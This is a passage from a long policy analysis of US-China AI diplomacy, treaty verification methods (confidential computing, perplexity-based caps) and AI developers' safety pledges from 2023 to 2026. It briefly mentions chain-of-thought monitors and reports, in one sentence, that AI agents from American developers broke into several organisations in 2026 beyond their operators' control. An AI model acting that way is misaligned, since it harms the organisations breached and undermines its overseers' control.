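| **Inspectors on site** | Established | Invasive |
| **Video tours directed by an auditor** | Relatively established | Fairly invasive |
| **Locating chips by how fast they answer trusted servers** | New | Shows where a chip is, not what it does |
| **Confidential computing** | Available in some leading chips | May not withstand the best attackers |
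| **Recording a data centre's outside traffic** | Research | Unknown cost and difficulty at full scale |
| **A neutral data centre for checks** | Proposed | Both sides must trust all the hardware |
| **New monitoring features inside chips** | Proposed | Would take years to spread |

The ratings of inspections, video tours and location checks come from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which deals mainly with American export controls but suggests that enforcing them would be a trial run for checking compliance with later treaties. Location checks work because signals take time to travel, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Beijing.

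Confidential computing lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues would use it as part of a longer procedure. While a data centre works, its hardware produces a short code that commits the owner to the exact data and programs involved without revealing them. The owner later sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the verdict.

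If a neutral data centre worked, it would be close to the top row of the table of inspections, where detecting violations does not harm the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman suggest a similar remedy, a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. They warn that states have to trust that party, and the infiltrated inspections in Iraq show why they might not. With a neutral data centre, states would have to trust machines instead of people, and each side would worry about hidden flaws in the chips.

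A second version of the procedure relies on network equipment instead of features inside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record evidence of the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The records would still need further checks to show whether the computation behind them was allowed. Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce some off-chip devices within months. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

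They judge that states could verify a joint AI project today, but could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They think five years of serious effort would make those rules verifiable, but that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would probably still be hard to verify. These are expert judgements about systems that nobody has yet built at full scale.

### Whether anyone can state the limit

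Inspectors need something definite to measure. The ideal rule would forbid developing or deploying a model until its developer had shown that it was safe, but nobody knows precisely what would show that. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore substitutes a cap on the computing power used for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

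Such a cap becomes less useful as developers find methods that get more from the same computing power. A treaty could also restrict research on new methods, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) shows how awkward that would be. Inspectors might have to review training runs for unfamiliar techniques or decide which changes to a model's training data count as forbidden improvements.

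On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring the model instead. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

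Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and before each one they assign a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a long text. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures, which OpenAI measured on its own unpublished computer code. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, they correspond to these probabilities:

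| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| **0.91** | GPT-4 | 40% |
| **0.76** | A model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 47% |
| **0.68 to 0.70** | Further "transformative" abilities, which OpenAI expects | About 50% |

One advantage of the measure is that a developer can track it during training and stop before crossing a line. It also captures better methods as well as extra chips, as a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted in its favour. The climate experiments with known and unknown thresholds suggest a further advantage, that rivals may cooperate more readily when everyone knows where the line is.

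Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Developers train and test their models on different data, so their perplexity scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also doesn't correspond directly to success at particular tasks. Models can become more capable by reasoning at length, without any fall in perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

OpenAI's history shows that the reasoning problem is serious. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress.

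Mowshowitz adds that models divide text into tokens differently, which affects the score. More fundamentally, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate, because the score also depends on a model's confidence.

The link between a score and a danger is equally uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess. If it is too low, developers could reach dangerous abilities while obeying the limit.

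Developers could also cheat by reporting the score of a weaker model or testing on easier text. Outside testers could prevent this with secret test data, perhaps in a neutral data centre, but they would need access to a developer's internal models as well as those on sale. Without that access, a company could build a hidden lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki also didn't name a first limit or starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

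OpenAI did give something up by publishing its scores, because competitors can use them to see how far it has got. But publishing scores doesn't itself slow OpenAI down, and the proposal would do so only if it set a limit that OpenAI would otherwise have crossed.

### How fast a cheater could break out

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that checks on declared chips cannot rule out a secret data centre. How much this matters depends on how much a cheater could do with few chips. Suppose a hidden site has one-twentieth of a country's declared computing power. A training run that takes three months on the declared chips would take five years there. If better methods cut the necessary computing by three-quarters, the run would take 15 months. A second three-quarters cut would bring it below four months.

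A rival with the same methods and 20 times as many chips could still overtake the cheater quickly if it found out about the cheating in time. York argued similarly that America could have caught up with a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The argument would fail for AI if the first few months of superintelligence were decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes.

By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a cap that leaves both countries with capable AI would need less monitoring than a total ban, because a small breach would change less.

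### Private owners and disagreement about the danger

Companies own most of the data centres and models that a treaty between the United States and China would have to cover. This may help, because in Coe and Vaynman's theory inspections are less threatening at civilian sites that play no part in national defence. This advantage shrinks as armed forces start to use the same facilities, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment.

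AI's civilian uses do not by themselves rule out a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms control deal limits something with civilian uses. But companies have secrets to protect. New monitoring features might also need the help of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and each government would suspect the other's designer of adding something beyond the agreed features.

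Agreement about the danger is harder to measure. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 25 statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media. Some described AI as a threat from specific adversaries that justified extraordinary measures, while others described it as a risk to manage through ordinary regulation. The study also found tension between treating AI as a national security matter and treating it as a danger to humanity, which Sears also described. This small set of texts shows how institutions talk about AI but doesn't establish what their leaders would accept in a negotiation.

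Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 meeting in Venice at which scientists from rival countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, stressed the need for AI verification. Maas thinks expert communities like this one can get arms control started, but they cannot commit a government.

### What higher stakes can do without verification

Suppose every payoff in the secret weapons example grows tenfold, while the project still costs 0.1 a year. A deal now saves 10 instead of 1, so both states want it much more. But the project's cost is now trivial compared with what it might win, so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 74 to 86 per cent. If spies and satellites still have only a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, the states are further from a deal than before.

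A growing shared danger, by contrast, makes cheating less attractive. With the original payoffs, if a cheat expects one success in five to end in a disaster that leaves it with nothing, a 29 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Spies and satellites alone could provide that. With no chance of detection, the cheat would have to expect about one success in three to end in disaster before honesty became the better choice.

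Fear can therefore substitute for verification, but only if each government is afraid and knows that its rival is too, as in the games described earlier.

Higher stakes could also persuade governments to pay for verification. Harack and colleagues say verification will not happen without political will, and they estimated in July 2025 that the necessary systems would take a few years of serious work. That leaves little time, since Pachocki expects that AI could begin to transform its own training methods as soon as 2027.

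## What the United States and China did, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and early December 2026, the United States and China signed declarations, held talks and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not built any of the verification systems an AI treaty would need. Over the same period, the American government repeatedly changed its limits on the chips Chinese companies could use, mostly tightening them.

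The table lists the two kinds of conduct side by side. "Channel" means a standing way to pass messages, and "talk" means anything else that did not commit either side to giving up speed or capability.

| Date | Steps towards each other | Kind | Competitive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oct–Nov 2023** | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks | Talk | US closes gaps in its chip controls |
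| **May 2024** | Officials meet in Geneva | Talk | US raises tariffs on Chinese chips |
| **Nov–Dec 2024** | Leaders agree that humans should control nuclear weapons | Talk | US restricts memory chips; China bans some metal exports |
| **Jan–Aug 2025** | None on AI safety | None | US declares a race for dominance, and blocks and then readmits one chip |
| **Oct–Dec 2025** | Trade truce; US allows sales of a better chip | Trade | China seeks to replace American chips |
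| **Apr–May 2026** | Officials explore an AI channel before a summit in Beijing | Talk | US accuses Chinese groups of copying its models |
| **Sept 2026** | Leaders agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Talk and a channel | Trump refuses to put brakes on AI |
| **Nov 2026** | Leaders endorse human control of AI in Shenzhen | Talk | US restricts remote use of chips in other countries |

None of these steps was costly restraint.

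### Chip controls and the first talks

The US chip controls predate the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022 and the alarm about AI that followed. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. A month earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". So the policy began out of fear of coming second in technology generally, especially military technology. Growing expectations of AI can explain only why later governments kept it.

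The first rules covered chips that were both fast and good at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked those too. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for cooperation on AI risks and opposed technological barriers.

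Two weeks later, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It listed problems of control among the possible causes. The United States and China both signed, agreeing on a description of a shared danger within weeks of a quarrel over chips. But the declaration did not require anyone to delay a model or train a smaller one.

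On 15 November 2023 Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. This is consistent with the two governments' public accounts, in which the United States raised China's misuse of AI and China objected to American restrictions.

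Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The Geneva talks might have failed for that reason, because the Chinese side believed the United States was using the danger to stay ahead, or because it did not believe in the danger. Better evidence might help if the Chinese side doubted the danger, but if it suspected American motives, the United States would have to offer something, probably chips. The newspaper's account doesn't show which explanation is right, and it names only American officials.

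General language caused less trouble. In 2024 each country co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI in the United Nations General Assembly.

The United States and China reached their only specific agreement on AI of the Biden years on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. Its wording still allows AI to help detect missiles or recommend targets, and neither side offered a way to check compliance. The pledge did not require either government to give up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. Sullivan valued it mainly as a first step, a "breaking of the seal".

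On 2 December 2024, the United States restricted sales to China of the high-speed memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 companies. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in electronics and weapons.

### The turn to winning in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day as investors grew alarmed at a cheap and capable Chinese model. Trump described the model as a wake-up call for American industry.

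At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. China signed the closing statement and the United States did not. This is weak evidence that the two countries had switched roles on safety, because the Paris statement said much less about catastrophic danger than the Bletchley Declaration had.

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It aimed to speed up American developers, mainly by removing regulations and building data centres faster. It also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government tests of leading models for national security risks.

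Three days later in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies. In an accompanying action plan, China supported safety standards and asked for wider access to the technology. China was short of chips, so it had an obvious interest in that access. It did not propose a general pause in AI development.

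American chip policy in 2025 is hard to reconcile with the language of a decisive race:

- In January, Biden's officials announced limits on chip exports to most of the world. Trump's officials cancelled them in May.
- In April the government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. It relented in July, and in August it agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue.
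- In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 per cent.

The cooperation reading predicts that export controls will ease or become something to bargain with. The United States did bargain with them, but it got no safety measures in exchange. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed. In October, Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, to a truce in which China suspended new limits on rare earths and the United States suspended an extension of its blacklist. The truce did not include a dialogue on AI risks.

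Trump's government allowed sales of better chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. It would have been unlikely to do so if it were convinced that AI would decide which country dominates the other. Officials argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They may be right, but they were assuming a long commercial contest in which customers matter more than a lead of a few months. The government may therefore have believed less in a decisive lead than its speeches suggested, and the speeches alone are weak evidence that high stakes drove it to race.

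### What Mythos changed

In spring 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing then prompted American officials to quietly explore reviving the idea of an emergency channel with China. Sullivan said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but had found little interest. In May he said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

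This is the best evidence in the record that fear can lead rivals to talk. The president, the rival and most of the trade disputes were the same as a few months before, but there was now a frightening AI model. However, the evidence comes from unnamed officials and from a former official who favours such talks.

Officials saw Mythos as a powerful cyberweapon that could threaten banks, hospitals and government databases. This gave leaders a reason to talk, because such a model would harm both countries if it escaped everyone's control or reached criminals. It also gave them another reason to race, because falling behind would leave America exposed to a rival government that had such a model. The United States acted on both reasons. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse the Chinese government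 of approving this.

It also matters that Mythos was American, because it widened the apparent gap between the two countries. When DeepSeek narrowed that gap in January 2025, Washington responded by talking about winning. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state with a clear lead may find it worthwhile to pause even while the laggard races. In 2026 the United States became more willing to talk, but it did not slow down.

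### Whether China is in the same race

The two-player models all assume that both sides want the same thing. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races and care most about spreading AI through their factories and the rest of their economy. Sullivan agreed that Chinese leaders were less preoccupied with AGI than Americans were, which made the danger of losing control of AI somewhat abstract to them.

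Others doubt this. Remler said China had not chosen to fall behind, since leaders of its top AI companies complained openly about a shortage of computing power. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said Americans find it hard to accept that China isn't focused on AGI and wonder whether it has a hidden programme in the mountains. He also pointed out that OpenAI was then worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion.

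If Kennedy and Sullivan are right, the United States could slow down at less risk than it thinks, because its closest rival is not pursuing the same goal as fast as it can. The United States would then be racing an imagined opponent, as Britain was with its railway on the Persian border. If Remler is right, China is racing as fast as its chips allow and would speed up if it got more. It is hard to tell from the evidence who is right, because a country that lacks the means to race looks much like one that has chosen not to. China's slower pace therefore can't be counted as restraint.

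### The September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to set up a Board of Trade, but the two countries did not reach an agreement on AI until September. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, before the agreement, he said that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026).

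Taken literally, the second remark corresponds to maximum enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Bessent was speaking at a political event and may not have meant it literally. The sale of H200s suggests his government didn't act on it consistently.

Less than two weeks later, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the first round of the new AI talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations and calls them candid, in-depth and constructive.

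Xi then visited Washington for three days, and by the end of the visit the two governments had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading, because Trump's government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Stan says the two presidents agreed on the term (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), but China called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement.

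Trump did not present any of this as a slowdown. Earlier that month he had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As Xi's visit ended, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

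The exchange on testing may matter more than the channel. Groups in the climate experiments cooperated only when they knew where the danger began. If American and Chinese testers agreed on which AI abilities are dangerous, their governments would at least be arguing about the same threshold, though shared testing methods would not slow anyone down by themselves.

More narrowly, the channel could help prevent retaliation for a break-in that no one ordered. AI agents from American developers broke into several organisations this way in 2026. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could correct that mistake, much as the hotline of 1963 was supposed to prevent a war over a misunderstanding.

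But a government that sends such a warning reveals what its models can do, that it has lost control of one, and perhaps which systems are vulnerable, so it would rather receive warnings than send them. Clear rules on when a government must report would help, but none are public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

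### Shenzhen and the new chip rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls further. The earlier rules mainly limited which chips could enter China. A Chinese company could still rent better chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, and train its models on them from Beijing. The new rules restrict such remote access. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

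The meeting itself was warm. The two governments then described its results on AI differently:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Military AI** | Humans must always take part in military decisions, and AI must not launch major operations alone | No mention |
| **Safety in general** | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | More communication to guard against safety risks, with AI always under human control |
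| **Chips** | Proper restrictions will be in place, with remote access curtailed | Opposition to the new rules |

The evidence for the military agreement is a television interview that Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's official account is compatible with Bessent's, since "always under human control" could cover weapons. The Shenzhen promise is broader than the one made in Lima, but only one government has described it, while both governments put the Lima promise in writing.

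The promise is also vague. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a human commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. Even the stricter version might mean little in practice, since an officer with ten minutes to approve 60 targets has ten seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI precisely so that it can decide faster than its enemies.

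Both sides have a reason to cheat on their understanding that humans will stay in charge of military AI, because an army that leaves out the human acts first, and nobody outside its command posts can see whether a person made the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Both sides also keep building military AI. In September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

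Bessent denied any conflict between the agreement and the race, which he said America must keep leading. He considered Chinese models dangerous and thought the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A danger can become a reason to race in this way when it comes from a rival's models, because getting further ahead seems to reduce it. But getting further ahead makes the danger worse if it comes from any sufficiently capable model, including one's own, and Bessent's remarks on competition did not address that case.

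Trump's position was also unclear. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and that "whoever wins SI wins". In Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are just about consistent if he wants rules that do not slow American companies down, but such rules would not count as restraint.

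The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the United States and China had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December.

### Danger, trade and the leaders' own interests

The timing of these steps could reflect fear of AI, the trade negotiations or what Trump and Xi wanted for themselves.

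Fear best explains why AI returned to the agenda in 2026. Trade cannot explain it, because the two governments negotiated over trade for much of 2025 without starting an AI dialogue, even though both had strong reasons to look cooperative. The change came after Mythos. The case for fear is weaker in 2023. The talks that year also followed a burst of public concern, about ChatGPT and its successors, but Biden and Xi had other reasons to meet at Woodside. They restored military contacts there after a bad year that had begun with a Chinese balloon flying over the United States.

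Trade explains much of the talks' form. Trade officials led both delegations and held the AI dialogue alongside their other business. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the previous two summits of 2026 had also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something easier than AI and chips, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust. Officials held their first talks on agriculture a few days after Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*.

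This arrangement has a drawback for safety because a dialogue that depends on the trade calendar can stop when a tariff dispute gets worse, and either side can demand a concession for continuing it. China did something like this in Geneva by turning the conversation to export controls. But trade officials can offer concessions on chips and tariffs in exchange for a limit on AI, which safety officials meeting alone could not have done.

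The timing of the announcements fits the leaders' political interests. Nearly every step came at a meeting between presidents. Presidents like to have something to announce after a meeting, and they can announce an incident channel before anyone decides how it works. Trump had just lost the midterm elections when he went to Shenzhen, and Chen thought a farm deal would help him at home. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources*, reported that Washington had pared back the agenda of the December G20 summit and was treating it as a setting for another meeting with Xi. Xi could show that he kept relations steady with an unpredictable president.

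Domestic politics can also work against cooperation. The chip rule of 16 November came amid a scandal over spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless. A government facing such a scandal has a reason to look firm on chips, whatever it believes about AI.

The two governments probably discussed AI in 2026 because of Mythos, and the trade talks gave them an occasion to do so. Neither explains why they did not agree to limits. The payoffs in the earlier models are more useful for explaining that.

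### How far relations allow them to go

A channel between the two governments may be close to the most that present relations allow. Before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race. The two governments have since gone further than that, but any next step would require one of them to give something up. A cap on training would take away part of the American lead. In one way it would be worse for China, which is behind and might stay behind if it accepted a cap.

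Beijing has not accepted a slowdown, and Sullivan's remark about traps suggests why. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for a similar reason when it was behind, but it accepted missile limits in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. China might therefore become more willing to accept limits as it catches up, although the United States would then have more reason to fear losing the race. The United States could also offer China more chips in return for limits on training, but it would be strengthening its rival before knowing whether China would keep its promise.

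Remler expressed an American version of the same suspicion, warning that Washington needs "clear-eyed expectations" when it negotiates with China. The Los Angeles Times notes that in earlier talks on trade and cybersecurity, Beijing claimed to be behind and won concessions that many in Washington later regretted.

The view that higher stakes drive rivals to race fits most of the record. Chip controls expanded to cover memory and then rented computing, American leaders spoke mainly about winning, and the agreements required little of anyone. This view fits the H200 sales less well, and it did not predict that a sudden advance in AI would revive talks that Trump's government had let lapse.

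On the cooperation reading, rivals first talk, then accept restraints, then verify them. By late 2026 the two governments had reached only the first stage. That alone does not refute the reading, since the Partial Test Ban took five years to negotiate and the Geneva meeting was only two and a half years ago. But the two governments have made little progress in that time. The channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles what American officials wanted in 2023, while the models it is meant to cover have become far more capable.

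The record cannot show whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma in which they don't trust each other, because neither has visibly held back, at some sacrifice to itself, to see how the other would respond.

### The British proposal and the summit in Miami

Other countries share the danger but have little chance of winning the race, so they have more reason to want limits. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching a point where it improves itself with little or no human involvement. He had asked Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, to publish a letter on the risks. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns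 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four aims for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should report risks and incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public, and criminals should be kept from using it.

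The third aim goes further than anything the United States and China have agreed, because independent checks are a form of verification. But the list sets no limit on how capable models may become or how fast developers may build them. Experts could certify that every company was managing its risks while all of them kept building as fast as they could. If the checks could delay a release, the compact would involve some restraint.

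Britain's practical advantage is its institute, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. The United States and China might also accept a third country's testers more readily than each other's, though Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral.

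enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis from early December, says the compact would need the consent of both the United States and China. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the plan as something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could set standards for its own members, but the most capable models come from the two countries whose willingness is in doubt. The same analysis expects Burnham to avoid any substantial move in Miami, where he takes over the presidency of the G20 from Trump, and to begin private talks instead.

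## What AI developers did, 2023 to 2026

No agreement between governments limited how fast companies could build AI, so any slowdown had to come from the developers themselves or from pressure within their own countries. For three years, the heads of the leading companies kept building AI while warning that it could cause a catastrophe. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to hold back some of their work, usually for weeks at a time.

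### Warnings without a slowdown, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. Amodei declined to sign because he worried that a slowdown could do more harm than good, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, an investment newsletter. Elon Musk signed, then announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later. A pause by the leaders would have helped him catch up, so his signature is weak evidence of restraint.

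That May, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, published an essay on governing superintelligence. The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes them as saying that superintelligence will be more powerful than any technology yet created. They suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, an idea similar to the pacing that OpenAI's leaders endorsed by name more than three years later.

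Later that month Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice, but neither the statement nor the forum delayed a model.

In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made promises that sound more demanding. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. A few days before the Seoul promises, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI, wrote that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios,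 *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

These company heads spoke of a shared danger as grave as nuclear war and still raced. They may have been in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a trust dilemma in which they didn't trust each other. Amodei later gave a third explanation, that the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone on a significant scale. He wrote that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, an early pause would have done little for safety. But the explanation is also convenient for his company, which spent those years catching up with OpenAI.

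### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers also adopted policies on when they would stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The next year it added in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor's models reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards, because its own models would then add little to the total risk.

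OpenAI put a similar clause in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its riskiest models need. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) sums up the clause as a rule that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well, but this leaves out the clause's conditions. OpenAI undertook to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

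Such clauses make sense in a trust dilemma, but they make everyone's safety depend on the least careful company. Suppose five developers have clauses like this, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its safeguards if the others do. The chance that all five keep them is only 59 per cent, and a single lapse would let the other four relax theirs. OpenAI's conditions should slow the spread of lapses, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

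Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, taking more care when its lead is bigger. The new policy also means that Anthropic promises the least caution in a close race, when the temptation to cut safety is strongest.

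Spending rose steeply over the same period. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans again in July.

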